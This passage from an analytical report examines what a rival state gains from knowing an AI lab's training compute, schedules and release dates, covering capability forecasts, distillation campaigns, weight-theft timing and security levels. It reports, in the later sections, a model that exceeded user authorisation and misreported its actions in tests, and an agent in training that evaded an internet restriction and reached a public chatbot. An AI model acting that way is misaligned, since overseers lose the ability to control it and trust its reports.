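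A rival can put the low and high ends of its compute range into this formula. At 20 tokens per parameter, 8 × 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 830 billion parameters, with a predicted loss of 1.81. With 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, the model has about 3 trillion parameters and a predicted loss of 1.77. The typical chance that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 16.4% to 17.0%. The thirteenfold error in compute makes little difference to the predicted loss, mainly because loss changes so slowly with compute. But small differences in loss can go with large differences in what a model can do, which matter to a rival state.

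The formula is also dated. The example extrapolates it to more than a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, and researchers at Epoch AI got noticeably different constants when they re-analysed the data in 2024. Labs no longer keep to 20 tokens per parameter, since a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. The largest K2 model trained on about 640 tokens for each parameter it uses at a time. A rival that knows only the total compute therefore doesn't know how the lab divided it between model size and training text.

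More recently, researchers have tried to predict scores on benchmarks, standard tests of skills such as coding or mathematics, directly from compute. Epoch AI reports that this works within one family of models, where the lab changes the size but little else. Its examples are GPT-4's coding scores and the scores of Meta's Llama 3 on a science test. Across families, which differ in training data and methods, compute still correlates with scores but predicts them less well.

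*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a newsletter post by tmychow, fits a curve to the eight text models in Meta's Llama 3 series and uses it to predict how much another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, should gain from having ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was on the curve or slightly above it. Eight models are few to base a forecast on, but the result is consistent with the view that larger pre-training runs were still bringing the expected gains in early 2025.

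A lab can forecast its new model's capability better than a rival can because, like the K2 team, it can first test small models of its own. A rival that knows only the compute total has to use a curve fitted to another lab's models and assume that the new model follows it.

Borrowed curves also go out of date as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three a year, with an interval from two to six. A rival that fitted its curve to two-year-old models would therefore have to treat each FLOP in the new run as equivalent to between 4 and 36 of the old ones, a ninefold uncertainty even if it knew the run's compute exactly. That range reflects the industry's average progress, but a single lab might have made a discovery that it has not published.

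A rival can instead forecast capability by extending the recent trend, which requires no knowledge of a particular run. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. Knowing a run's secret compute total improves on the trend forecast only if the run is unusually large or small for its time and the difference in size leads to a difference in capability.

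### Where size misled

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a model improving on its predecessor without more training compute. Each earlier whole-numbered version of GPT had used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a GPT-5 that followed this pattern would have used 10^27 FLOP in pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than even GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

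Until 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they learned to train reasoning models, and tripling the small amount of post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling the much larger amount used for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a lab that spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can match a model that previously took $200 million and $2 million. Epoch warns that the estimate is rough because the data are limited and the savings vary between benchmarks.

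OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training a larger model requires more experiments, more compute for each one and more specially prepared data, and by then Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5 as a disaster because it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

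If a rival state had obtained the compute totals for both models in the spring of 2025, it would have seen that the later run was smaller and probably expected a weaker model. In the earlier crash programme example, the probability of a jump fell to 11% after news of a smaller run, and the rival waited. Good's theorem does not rule out this mistake, because its expected values are calculated from the decision-maker's own probabilities. If those probabilities are based on an outdated link between size and capability, the rival will expect to gain from a fact that misleads it.

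A rival that had followed OpenAI's overall spending might have forecast GPT-5's capability better than one that knew the exact size of the final training run. Epoch AI estimates, from press projections, that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was therefore probably higher than for GPT-4.5, even though the final run was smaller.

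Some people also misjudge a model after its release. The commentary *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* argues that many in Washington quickly took GPT-5 as a sign that progress was stalling, although its reasoning versions were the best models of their kind.

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best on mathematics and coding. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value, as investors wondered whether advanced AI needed so many chips.

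DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, so anyone who read the V3 report in December could work out the size of the pre-training run several weeks before R1 appeared. An observer who tracked only that run would have missed the reinforcement learning that made the difference, and could not have predicted its effect from the run's size. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, 5% of the amount used for V3 and equivalent to three days on the V3 cluster.

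A share price is an imperfect measure of how surprised AI specialists were. Many investors had probably never read the V3 report, and specialists had been able to try a preview of R1 since November. But the specialists learned something from using the model that they could not have learned from its compute total.

A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, estimates that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much pre-training compute as the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI has not published its total, so its side of the comparison is a guess. DeepSeek reports that the original R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, while OpenAI reports 36.7% for GPT-4.5. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% and R1 scored 30.1%. Size still seems to be a fair guide to how much a model knows. It is a much poorer guide to ability in mathematics, and perhaps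 in coding and hacking, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A rival state is also likely to worry about those skills.

Labs are still building larger models. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. One reason was that post-training compute, which by one estimate had been growing tenfold every four months, would soon rival the rest of the budget and could not keep growing that fast for much more than a year. OpenAI has described Astra as its largest training run so far, which fits the prediction. A very large run may again be a sign of a very capable model, as it was before 2024.

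Reinforcement learning now involves very large training runs, such as the one OpenAI put on hold in the summer of 2026. A rival that learned only the combined compute total could not tell a model with vast knowledge and light post-training from a smaller one that had been trained on mathematics and coding for months. It would need separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and some idea of how efficiently the lab uses each. The lab already accounts for all of this in its own predicted scores, which it checks against interim results during training. A rival that obtained those scores would gain little from also learning the size of the run.

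## Forecasting when a model will be released

To forecast when a model will reach the public, a rival starts with the date training ends and adds the release lag, which is the time the lab takes to release the model after training. A leaked memo or an executive's post sometimes reveals the end date. The lag is harder to learn because it depends partly on tests the lab has not yet run, so even a well-placed spy could report only the lab's guess.

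### How long labs wait

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 dates the end of training to August 2022, and the company released the model on 14 March 2023. Labs have seldom given both dates since, so for later models the best available starting point is often the end of pre-training.

| Model | Training milestone | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Training finished in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
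| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Training reportedly finished in September 2024 | 27 February 2025 | 5 to 6 months |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Pre-training complete by early January 2025 | 17 February 2025 | About 6 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Training data runs to March 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Less than 12 weeks |
| Spud (OpenAI) | Pre-training finished by March 2026 | Altman expected a strong model "in a few weeks" | Weeks, if OpenAI kept to that |

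Anthropic didn't say when it finished training Claude Opus 4, but training can't have ended before the newest data was added, which puts an upper limit on the lag between the end of training and release. Most of the other lags include post-training, so they are longer than they would be if measured from the end of all training. Most of the 2026 models are missing because their dates aren't available. Even for Astra, OpenAI does not seem to have published when training ended.

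Even GPT-4's release date depends on what counts as a release. Microsoft gave some users a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, and confirmed five weeks later that it had been running on GPT-4. If that counts as the release, the lag between training and release was five to six months, and a rival watching for the name GPT-4 would have missed the model's first appearance.

In October 2024, The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to release a model codenamed Orion by December, and that the company's researchers had celebrated the end of its training in September. Altman dismissed the report as fake news, but later confirmed that Orion was GPT-4.5, which came out at the end of February 2025. A rival that believed the report would have known about the model but expected its release at least eight weeks too early.

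The lag between the end of pre-training and release ranges from about 6 weeks to about 30 in the table, which limits how much an exact end date would improve a forecast. Suppose a rival knows only the month in which pre-training ended, so its estimate of the end date could be off by two weeks either way. The lag adds an error of up to 12 weeks either way. If the two errors are independent, they combine to about 12.2 weeks (the square root of 2² + 12²), and knowing the exact end date reduces that to 12. The exact date would help more if the lab kept to a regular timetable. If the lag always fell between 4 and 8 weeks, knowing the date would cut the error from 2.8 weeks to 2.

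A rival can also forecast releases from a lab's habits. OpenAI planned to follow September's Astra with an update called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. An observer who expected something new from OpenAI every month or two would have been roughly right. Rai (2026) points out in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI has unveiled products at its developer conference before, so the conference date, 29 September that year, is another clue. For small updates, knowing the secret date improves on a guess from public information by a few weeks at most. Models from much larger training runs appear less often, so a rival has fewer past releases to extrapolate from.

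### Preparing to distil a new model

Distillation cannot start until the distiller can query the stronger model, so a distiller would probably want to know the release date early. Labs can measure how quickly distillers respond to a release because the queries arrive on the labs' own servers.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on answers from its Claude models. MiniMax ran the largest campaign, with more than 13 million exchanges aimed at coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic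 to the new model within 24 hours.

MiniMax presumably had its accounts and questions ready and only had to switch them to a different model. A company in that position gains about a day from knowing the release date in advance. An extra day adds little even to a very large campaign. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and peaked at nearly 3 million a day. Another day at that peak would have added about 2% to the total.

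Longer notice could be more useful, because a lab that knew months ahead that a much stronger model was coming might schedule its own post-training for the weeks after the release, or hold back some of its budget. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a distiller can also adapt mid-project, though Anthropic did not report how much the late switch improved the finished model.

All this is Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells the model in question and argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic can count requests to each of its models directly, so the 24-hour figure is probably sound if the accounts belonged to MiniMax. It based that attribution on technical data about the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and confirmed the timing against MiniMax's public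 product roadmap, so publishing the roadmap helped Anthropic identify MiniMax.

Later evidence suggests that distillation has become a permanent operation for several Chinese developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs since the company's first disclosure. It attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, compared with just over 150,000 in the February post, and more than 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, and the totals mix different activities. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Moonshot were passing some of their own customers' questions to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers, and keeping the exchanges as training material. A developer that does this every day needs very little preparation when a new model comes out.

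Two days before that report, on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). They say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available line.

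The advisory is a poor source for estimating reaction times because some of its dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have merged several periods into one.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as baseless on 9 September and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also claimed American developers have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, which would make the complaint a double standard. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed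 China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer AP's questions.

NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but not that it directed them. A state whose spies learned a release date would still have to pass it to a company that could use it, and would risk exposing the source to save that company a day.

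A distiller also can't tell from a release date how useful the new model's answers will be. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skill, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. Anthropic has also introduced new protections alongside new models, including one in Fable 5.1 that makes it harder to draw out the model's private reasoning. A distiller that had planned its year around Fable's launch could have found that safeguards blocked the part it wanted.

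A state that relies on distillation is also likely to remain behind the lab it copies, whether or not it knows the release date. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that foreign companies using distillation could not replicate the full capabilities of American models but sold similar ones at a lower price, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

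### Launches, defences and diplomacy

A rival state's labs could use advance notice to choose their launch dates. A lab with a model nearly ready might release it a week before a stronger American one, so that the first reviews compare it with the older generation. If the model would compare poorly anyway, the lab might wait until attention had moved on. The gain is mostly publicity, and only a lab with a nearly finished model can benefit, since a few weeks is too little time to complete a training run.

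Labs rarely explain their launch dates, so it is hard to tell how often they react to each other. OpenAI released a model in November 2026 a few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, but that could be a coincidence, and investors already knew about the debut. Anthropic describes one case in which a distiller's timing followed its own product calendar. Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, and most of its campaign against Claude began as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi used the trial to collect conversations to replay through Claude.

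A state has a stronger reason to want advance notice of a model that is good at hacking. Its hospitals, ministries and power companies need time to find out what systems they run, repair known flaws and replace equipment that its makers no longer support, which can easily take months. Astra's release began less than four weeks after OpenAI's first public warning. A state that had learned in the spring that such a model was likely by autumn could have started earlier, and the work would have been worth doing even if the forecast had been wrong.

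A foreign government worried about a model's dangers may do better to forecast the end of training than the release date, because the danger starts when the model works. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, and Rai mentions another experimental OpenAI model that accessed an Australian health system's database. The government might also worry that American agencies would use a model before the public could.

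The period before release can also help defenders. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, propose that labs use it as an "adaptation buffer", giving security firms early access so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers can use the public model. A rival state's own security firms would probably not get this access and would have to prepare without the model. Early warning of the release is therefore more valuable to them than to American firms that can already test their systems with it.

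Diplomats could also use advance notice of a release. A government that expected an American lab to announce a large advance shortly before a summit could prepare proposals on AI or try to move the talks. If it expected the advance to prompt tighter American export controls, it could bring forward chip purchases that were still legal. But a government does not need much warning to issue a statement. China's ministries answered the American advisory within a day, when talks between President Trump and Xi Jinping were planned for later that month. Chip purchases take longer to arrange, and a forecast could influence them months ahead, though the buyer would also have to guess how Washington would react to the model.

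### Finished models that stay in the lab

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days before the month of its planned release. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but in tests it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and did not always report its actions accurately. Rai reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. A rival that obtained the launch plan in early September would have prepared for a release that did not take place, as would the lab's own managers.

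OpenAI planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, which might shape later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If 6.2 was developed from the shelved model, a forecast of "October" was between two and a half and seven weeks early. A diplomat could tolerate that error, but it is longer than the gap OpenAI had planned between some of its releases.

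A pause can also delay the end of training. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better precautions. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so this delay was separate from the pause in that model's release. In mid-November, Bloomberg reported that the company had only recently resumed training, with the models cut off from the internet. A schedule stolen in August would have been out of date by October, and a rival could have learned that from press reports.

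Labs keep some models internal by choice. Delaney and Acharya say that each major model spends months in internal use before release, for testing and refinement. They give no dates, and Grok 3's six weeks suggests the period can be shorter. Their main argument is that once a model can do much of the work of an engineer or researcher, the lab may gain more by using it to build the next model than by selling it to competitors. They expect the gap between private and public capability to widen, and think some important systems may never be released.

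In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it did not intend to release the model for months. A rival that tested GPT-5, released that month, would have underestimated what OpenAI could already do in mathematics. But OpenAI had announced the Olympiad result in July, so a rival could learn of the gap without spying. Inside information is worth more when a lab keeps such a model secret.

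If a lab's internal models improve as fast as the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 14 points a year, a rival that judges the lab only by its released models will underrate it by about 1.6 points when release comes six weeks after training ends, and by about 8 points when it comes seven months after. A rival that knows training has ended can correct for this, at least roughly, even if the lab never sets a release date.

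Labs also release some models only to selected customers, which affects distillers and defenders differently. The general public cannot use Anthropic's Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil either one, although its report covers months of heavy campaigns against its generally available models. It may have missed some attempts, but distillers seem to depend on broad access, so a limited launch is of little use to them. A state that fears a model's hacking ability, however, has to account for it as soon as the first customers have the model, or earlier.

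A rival cannot use a model just by knowing that it exists. Delaney and Acharya argue that a state that wants to reach the frontier, rather than follow a few months behind, would have to steal the model while it was still inside the lab.

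## Timing an attempt to steal model weights

There are no weights to steal before a training run starts. The weights improve during the run, and once it ends the model begins to lose its edge as other developers catch up. Delaney and Acharya therefore argue that a thief who wants a frontier model can't wait for its release. They think theft could be far more attractive than training a comparable model, which costs close to $1 billion and needs chips that American export controls are meant to keep from rivals.

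If they are right, the date training ends is one of the most useful facts a spy could report. How useful it is depends on how fast the weights gain and lose value, and on whether the thief can choose when to steal them.

### Who could steal a model, and what else they might take

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, is a common starting point for discussions of weight theft. It sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level to match each class. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI labs.

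| Level | Attackers that a lab at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations, of which the top states can run more than 100 a year |
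| 5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most |

A rival state belongs in the last two rows. In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Google claimed alignment with level 2 in its model card for Gemini 2.5, according to Delaney and Acharya. A lab at that level is not equipped to stop a leading intelligence agency at any time. The agency could learn from the training schedule what it would get, but not when it could succeed. Since even the strongest states run few top-priority operations, the schedule might also help one decide which lab is worth the effort.

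A state could also steal a lab's know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework to techniques such as more efficient training methods or better ways of choosing data. A thief can use a model as soon as they have its weights, while a stolen technique can improve every model they train from then on, but only if they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

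Techniques have no completion date. They exist in code, documents and researchers' heads, and a researcher can explain some of the most valuable ones in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time before someone else discovers a technique or a better one replaces it its "shelf life". This ranges from weeks to years, and they expect it to influence what attackers target. A training schedule gives a spy only one hint about techniques, which is that by the start date the lab has settled on a recipe it trusts with a large part of its computing power.

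### What a half-trained model is worth

A thief who steals the weights too early gets a checkpoint from an unfinished run. The scaling law in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), gives a first estimate of what that checkpoint is worth. The table applies the formula to a model of Chinchilla's size, 70 billion parameters, at four points in a run of 1.4 trillion tokens.

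| Share of the run completed | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Typical chance given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 billion | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 10% | 140 billion | 2.08 | 12.4% |
| 50% | 0.7 trillion | 1.97 | 13.9% |
| 100% | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14.4% |

The predicted loss falls by 0.39 between the 1% point and the halfway point of the run, and by only another 0.035 in the second half. On these figures, a thief who stole the weights at the halfway point would get nearly all of the improvement, and knowing the exact end date would hardly help.

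The loss curve is even flatter for a model trained on more text. If the 70-billion-parameter model were trained on 640 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for the largest K2 model, the second half of the run would lower its predicted loss by only 0.013.

These estimates overstate how good a checkpoint is, mainly because of the learning rate, which sets how far the training algorithm moves the weights after each batch. Labs usually start with large steps and shrink them towards the end so that the model can settle. Hoffmann and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold over each run and matched the schedule to the run's planned length, so their formula describes finished models. Halfway through a run, the learning rate is still high because the schedule is twice as long as the training completed so far.

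The team found that performance dropped clearly when the schedule was more than 25% too long for the run. For a checkpoint taken halfway through, the schedule is 100% too long, so the true loss would be above 1.97, though the formula can't be used to calculate how far above. In another experiment, models trained with a newer algorithm overtook those trained with an older one only about 80% of the way through, but finished notably better. A thief comparing two half-trained models could easily pick the wrong one.

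Researchers have made a similar mistake. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an influential 2020 scaling study extrapolated from unfinished training runs and so wrongly favoured larger models trained for fewer steps.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also tested how well the formula predicts the loss of large runs from small ones, and found that its errors grew as the gap in compute widened. This weakness matters more for the models of 2026 than for Chinchilla, because the table stays close in scale to the runs that Hoffmann and colleagues measured, while frontier runs are much larger.

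A pre-training checkpoint also has not been through post-training, the step that gave DeepSeek's R1 most of its skill in mathematics. A state whose own labs are good at post-training could do much of it themselves, and with enough chips those labs could finish the pre-training too. A state without those resources would have a model that continues text fluently but is poor at the tasks the state wanted it for. Such a state would most need to know when post-training will end, which is also the date the lab is least sure of.

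Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every 5.2 months. If a state steals the weights when only half the training compute has been used, it therefore gets a model that is at best like one the lab could have finished roughly five months earlier. That is a serious loss if the finished model would have kept its edge for only seven months.

### How long a stolen model keeps its edge

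A stolen model gives a state an advantage only until it can download an equally good one for free. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If a lab releases its model three months after training ends, and open models match it four months after that, a state that steals the model on the last day of training gets seven months of advantage, compared with four if it steals the model on the day of release.

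Acting early gains the rival state three months, which is the release lag. This gain doesn't depend on how long open models take to catch up, but it matters less if they take a long time.

| Release lag | Time for open models to catch up | Advantage if stolen when training ends | Advantage if stolen at release | Share lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks, about that of Grok 3 | 4 months | 5.5 months | 4 months | 27% |
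| 3 months | 4 months | 7 months | 4 months | 43% |
| 3 months | 8 months | 11 months | 8 months | 27% |
| 7 months, as for GPT-4 | 4 months | 11 months | 4 months | 64% |

Four months may be too short an estimate of the time needed to catch up. Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 points on its capabilities index. The best models have recently gained 14 points a year, so they take nearly seven months to gain 8. OpenAI took more than eight months to make a gain of about that size, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

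Public benchmarks may also overstate the ability of open models. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some people who run private tests use outside services to host the open models, which may make the models perform worse. The 8-month row in the table shows the result if the post is right.

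A state might also compare the stolen weights with what its own labs can build. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in June 2026 that the United States led China by six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same article cites Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely closed the gap in quality. If we use Sacks's figure instead of the four months, theft at the end of training gives China an advantage of 9 to 12 months. If Stanford is right, a released American model is hardly worth stealing, and almost all the value of theft comes from having the model in the months before release.

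These sums count every month of advantage equally and leave out the time the thief needs to set up the model. If setup takes a month, both figures fall by one. But some benefits last longer than the edge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, and a model that is good at AI research could help its new owner build the next one. A thief that wants the model for research has more reason to hurry, since an early start would carry over into later models.

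### Lasting access and single chances

A thief who misses the end of training by a few weeks can still get most of the benefit, because the lab keeps the finished weights. RAND lists five settings in which a lab may have to protect them: training, research on trained models, internal use, service to customers, and use by another organisation on its own machines. All but the first can continue long after the run ends. By the calculation above, an attacker who is a month late still gets six of the seven months.

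An intruder who stays inside a lab's systems needs a schedule even less. It would see new checkpoints as the lab saved them and could learn from the lab's records when training had finished. RAND states that most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled groups that settle into a network and remain there, go undiscovered for years. The study it cites is about how long undisclosed software flaws survive, not how long intruders stay hidden. But an intruder would need to stay hidden for only a few months to be present for an entire 90-day run.

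The schedule is more useful to an attacker with a single chance. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a mathematical model of when a state should use a weapon that it may lose by using. The timing depends on the weapon's stealth, which is its ability to stay undiscovered after use, and its persistence, which is its ability to stay undiscovered if the owner holds it back. The less persistent a weapon is, the sooner the owner should use it, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack*.

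The same reasoning shows what a training schedule is worth to a thief. Suppose a state can make only one attempt and thinks training is equally likely to have just ended or to end in two months. A finished model is worth seven months of advantage if the state steals it at once, and five if it waits two months after training ends. A half-trained model is worth two months, roughly the seven months for a finished model minus five for the missing compute. The state does not know whether it will still have the opportunity in two months.

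| Chance that the opportunity lasts two more months | Average result of acting now | Average result of waiting | Average result if the state knows the date | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

A state that expects to lose its chance very soon should act now regardless of when training ends, so it gains nothing from learning the date. The date is worth most, 1.6 months of advantage, when the opportunity is likely enough to last that waiting is reasonable, but not certain to. If the opportunity is sure to last, the date is still worth a month, because the state has only one attempt and doesn't want to waste it on a half-trained model. The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact size.

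The date could also help a state that can choose when its opportunity begins, even if the opportunity will be brief. To plan the operation around the schedule, the state has to know the date well in advance. A date learned months ahead may be wrong by the time it matters, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed.

None of the incidents these works describe shows a state timing a theft to a training run. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both leaked after the lab had shared copies with outsiders, and RAND attributes neither leak to a state. Delaney and Acharya mention a hacker who entered OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, but who had no known ties to a foreign government. They also describe how a US government employee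 accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. An attacker could not have chosen the date of that exposure, and access to a model is not the same as a copy of its weights.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that states don't do this. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most ambitious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

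In the fictional scenario AI 2027, China steals the weights of the leading American project after falling behind in software progress. Its leaders act because of China's position in the race, which they could judge without knowing when any American training run would end.

### The same dates in the lab's hands

A lab knows its own schedule better than any rival does, and can use it to decide when to protect its weights most heavily. If a theft is equally likely on any day of the seven months after training ends, and the harm is proportional to the advantage the thief gains, two-thirds of the expected harm falls in the three months before release.

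The months before release are also when the lab is freest to restrict access to the model. RAND points out that a commercial model has to be available online at almost any time, which limits how far a lab can isolate it. Before release, no customers depend on the model, although testers and researchers still need to work with it.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some said a lab could not secure the weights without cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable. The most controversial security measures were those that experts expected to hurt productivity and collaboration. A strict limit that lasts from the end of training until release would do less harm to both than a permanent one, so knowing the dates might make some of these measures easier to accept.

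Other protections take too long to set up for a lab to time them to a particular training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that an organisation is unlikely to put secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks in place quickly when circumstances change. They advise labs that may need strong protection within several years to start preparing early. If such work takes two years, a lab has to plan it around models it hasn't yet begun to train.

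Raising protection at the end of each run can also reveal the date a lab wants to hide, because an observer may notice the lab cutting access or calling in extra security staff. The lab can make the date harder to infer by tightening security some weeks before training ends and keeping it tight past the release, but its researchers then have to work under the restrictions for longer.

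## Deciding how much to invest and how much risk to take

A state that never tries to steal a model can still use knowledge of a lab's training schedule and scale to set its own AI policy. It can compare the lab's next training run with its own labs' plans to judge whether it is ahead, level or far behind. It might then spend more, cut safety work to save time, propose an agreement to slow down, or stop trying to win.

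Suppose a state estimates that an American lab's next run will use four times as much training compute as the largest run its own labs can manage. Frontier training compute doubles about every 5.2 months, so the state is roughly ten months behind. But if it based its estimate on the site's power use, the estimate could easily be off by a factor of nearly two in either direction, and the real gap could be anywhere from 5 to 15 months. The gap in capability is even less certain, because better training methods can make up for a smaller run, as they did for GPT-5.

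The state can use the dates to work out how long it has to respond. If the American run ends in three months and the state's next large data centre opens in a year, more money can't produce an equal model in time. Shortening safety tests saves time immediately and needs no new chips, so a state in a hurry may find it more tempting than spending more. Whether it benefits the state depends on what the other side does, which is why researchers have studied the question with game theory.

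### A race with known capabilities

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

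A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

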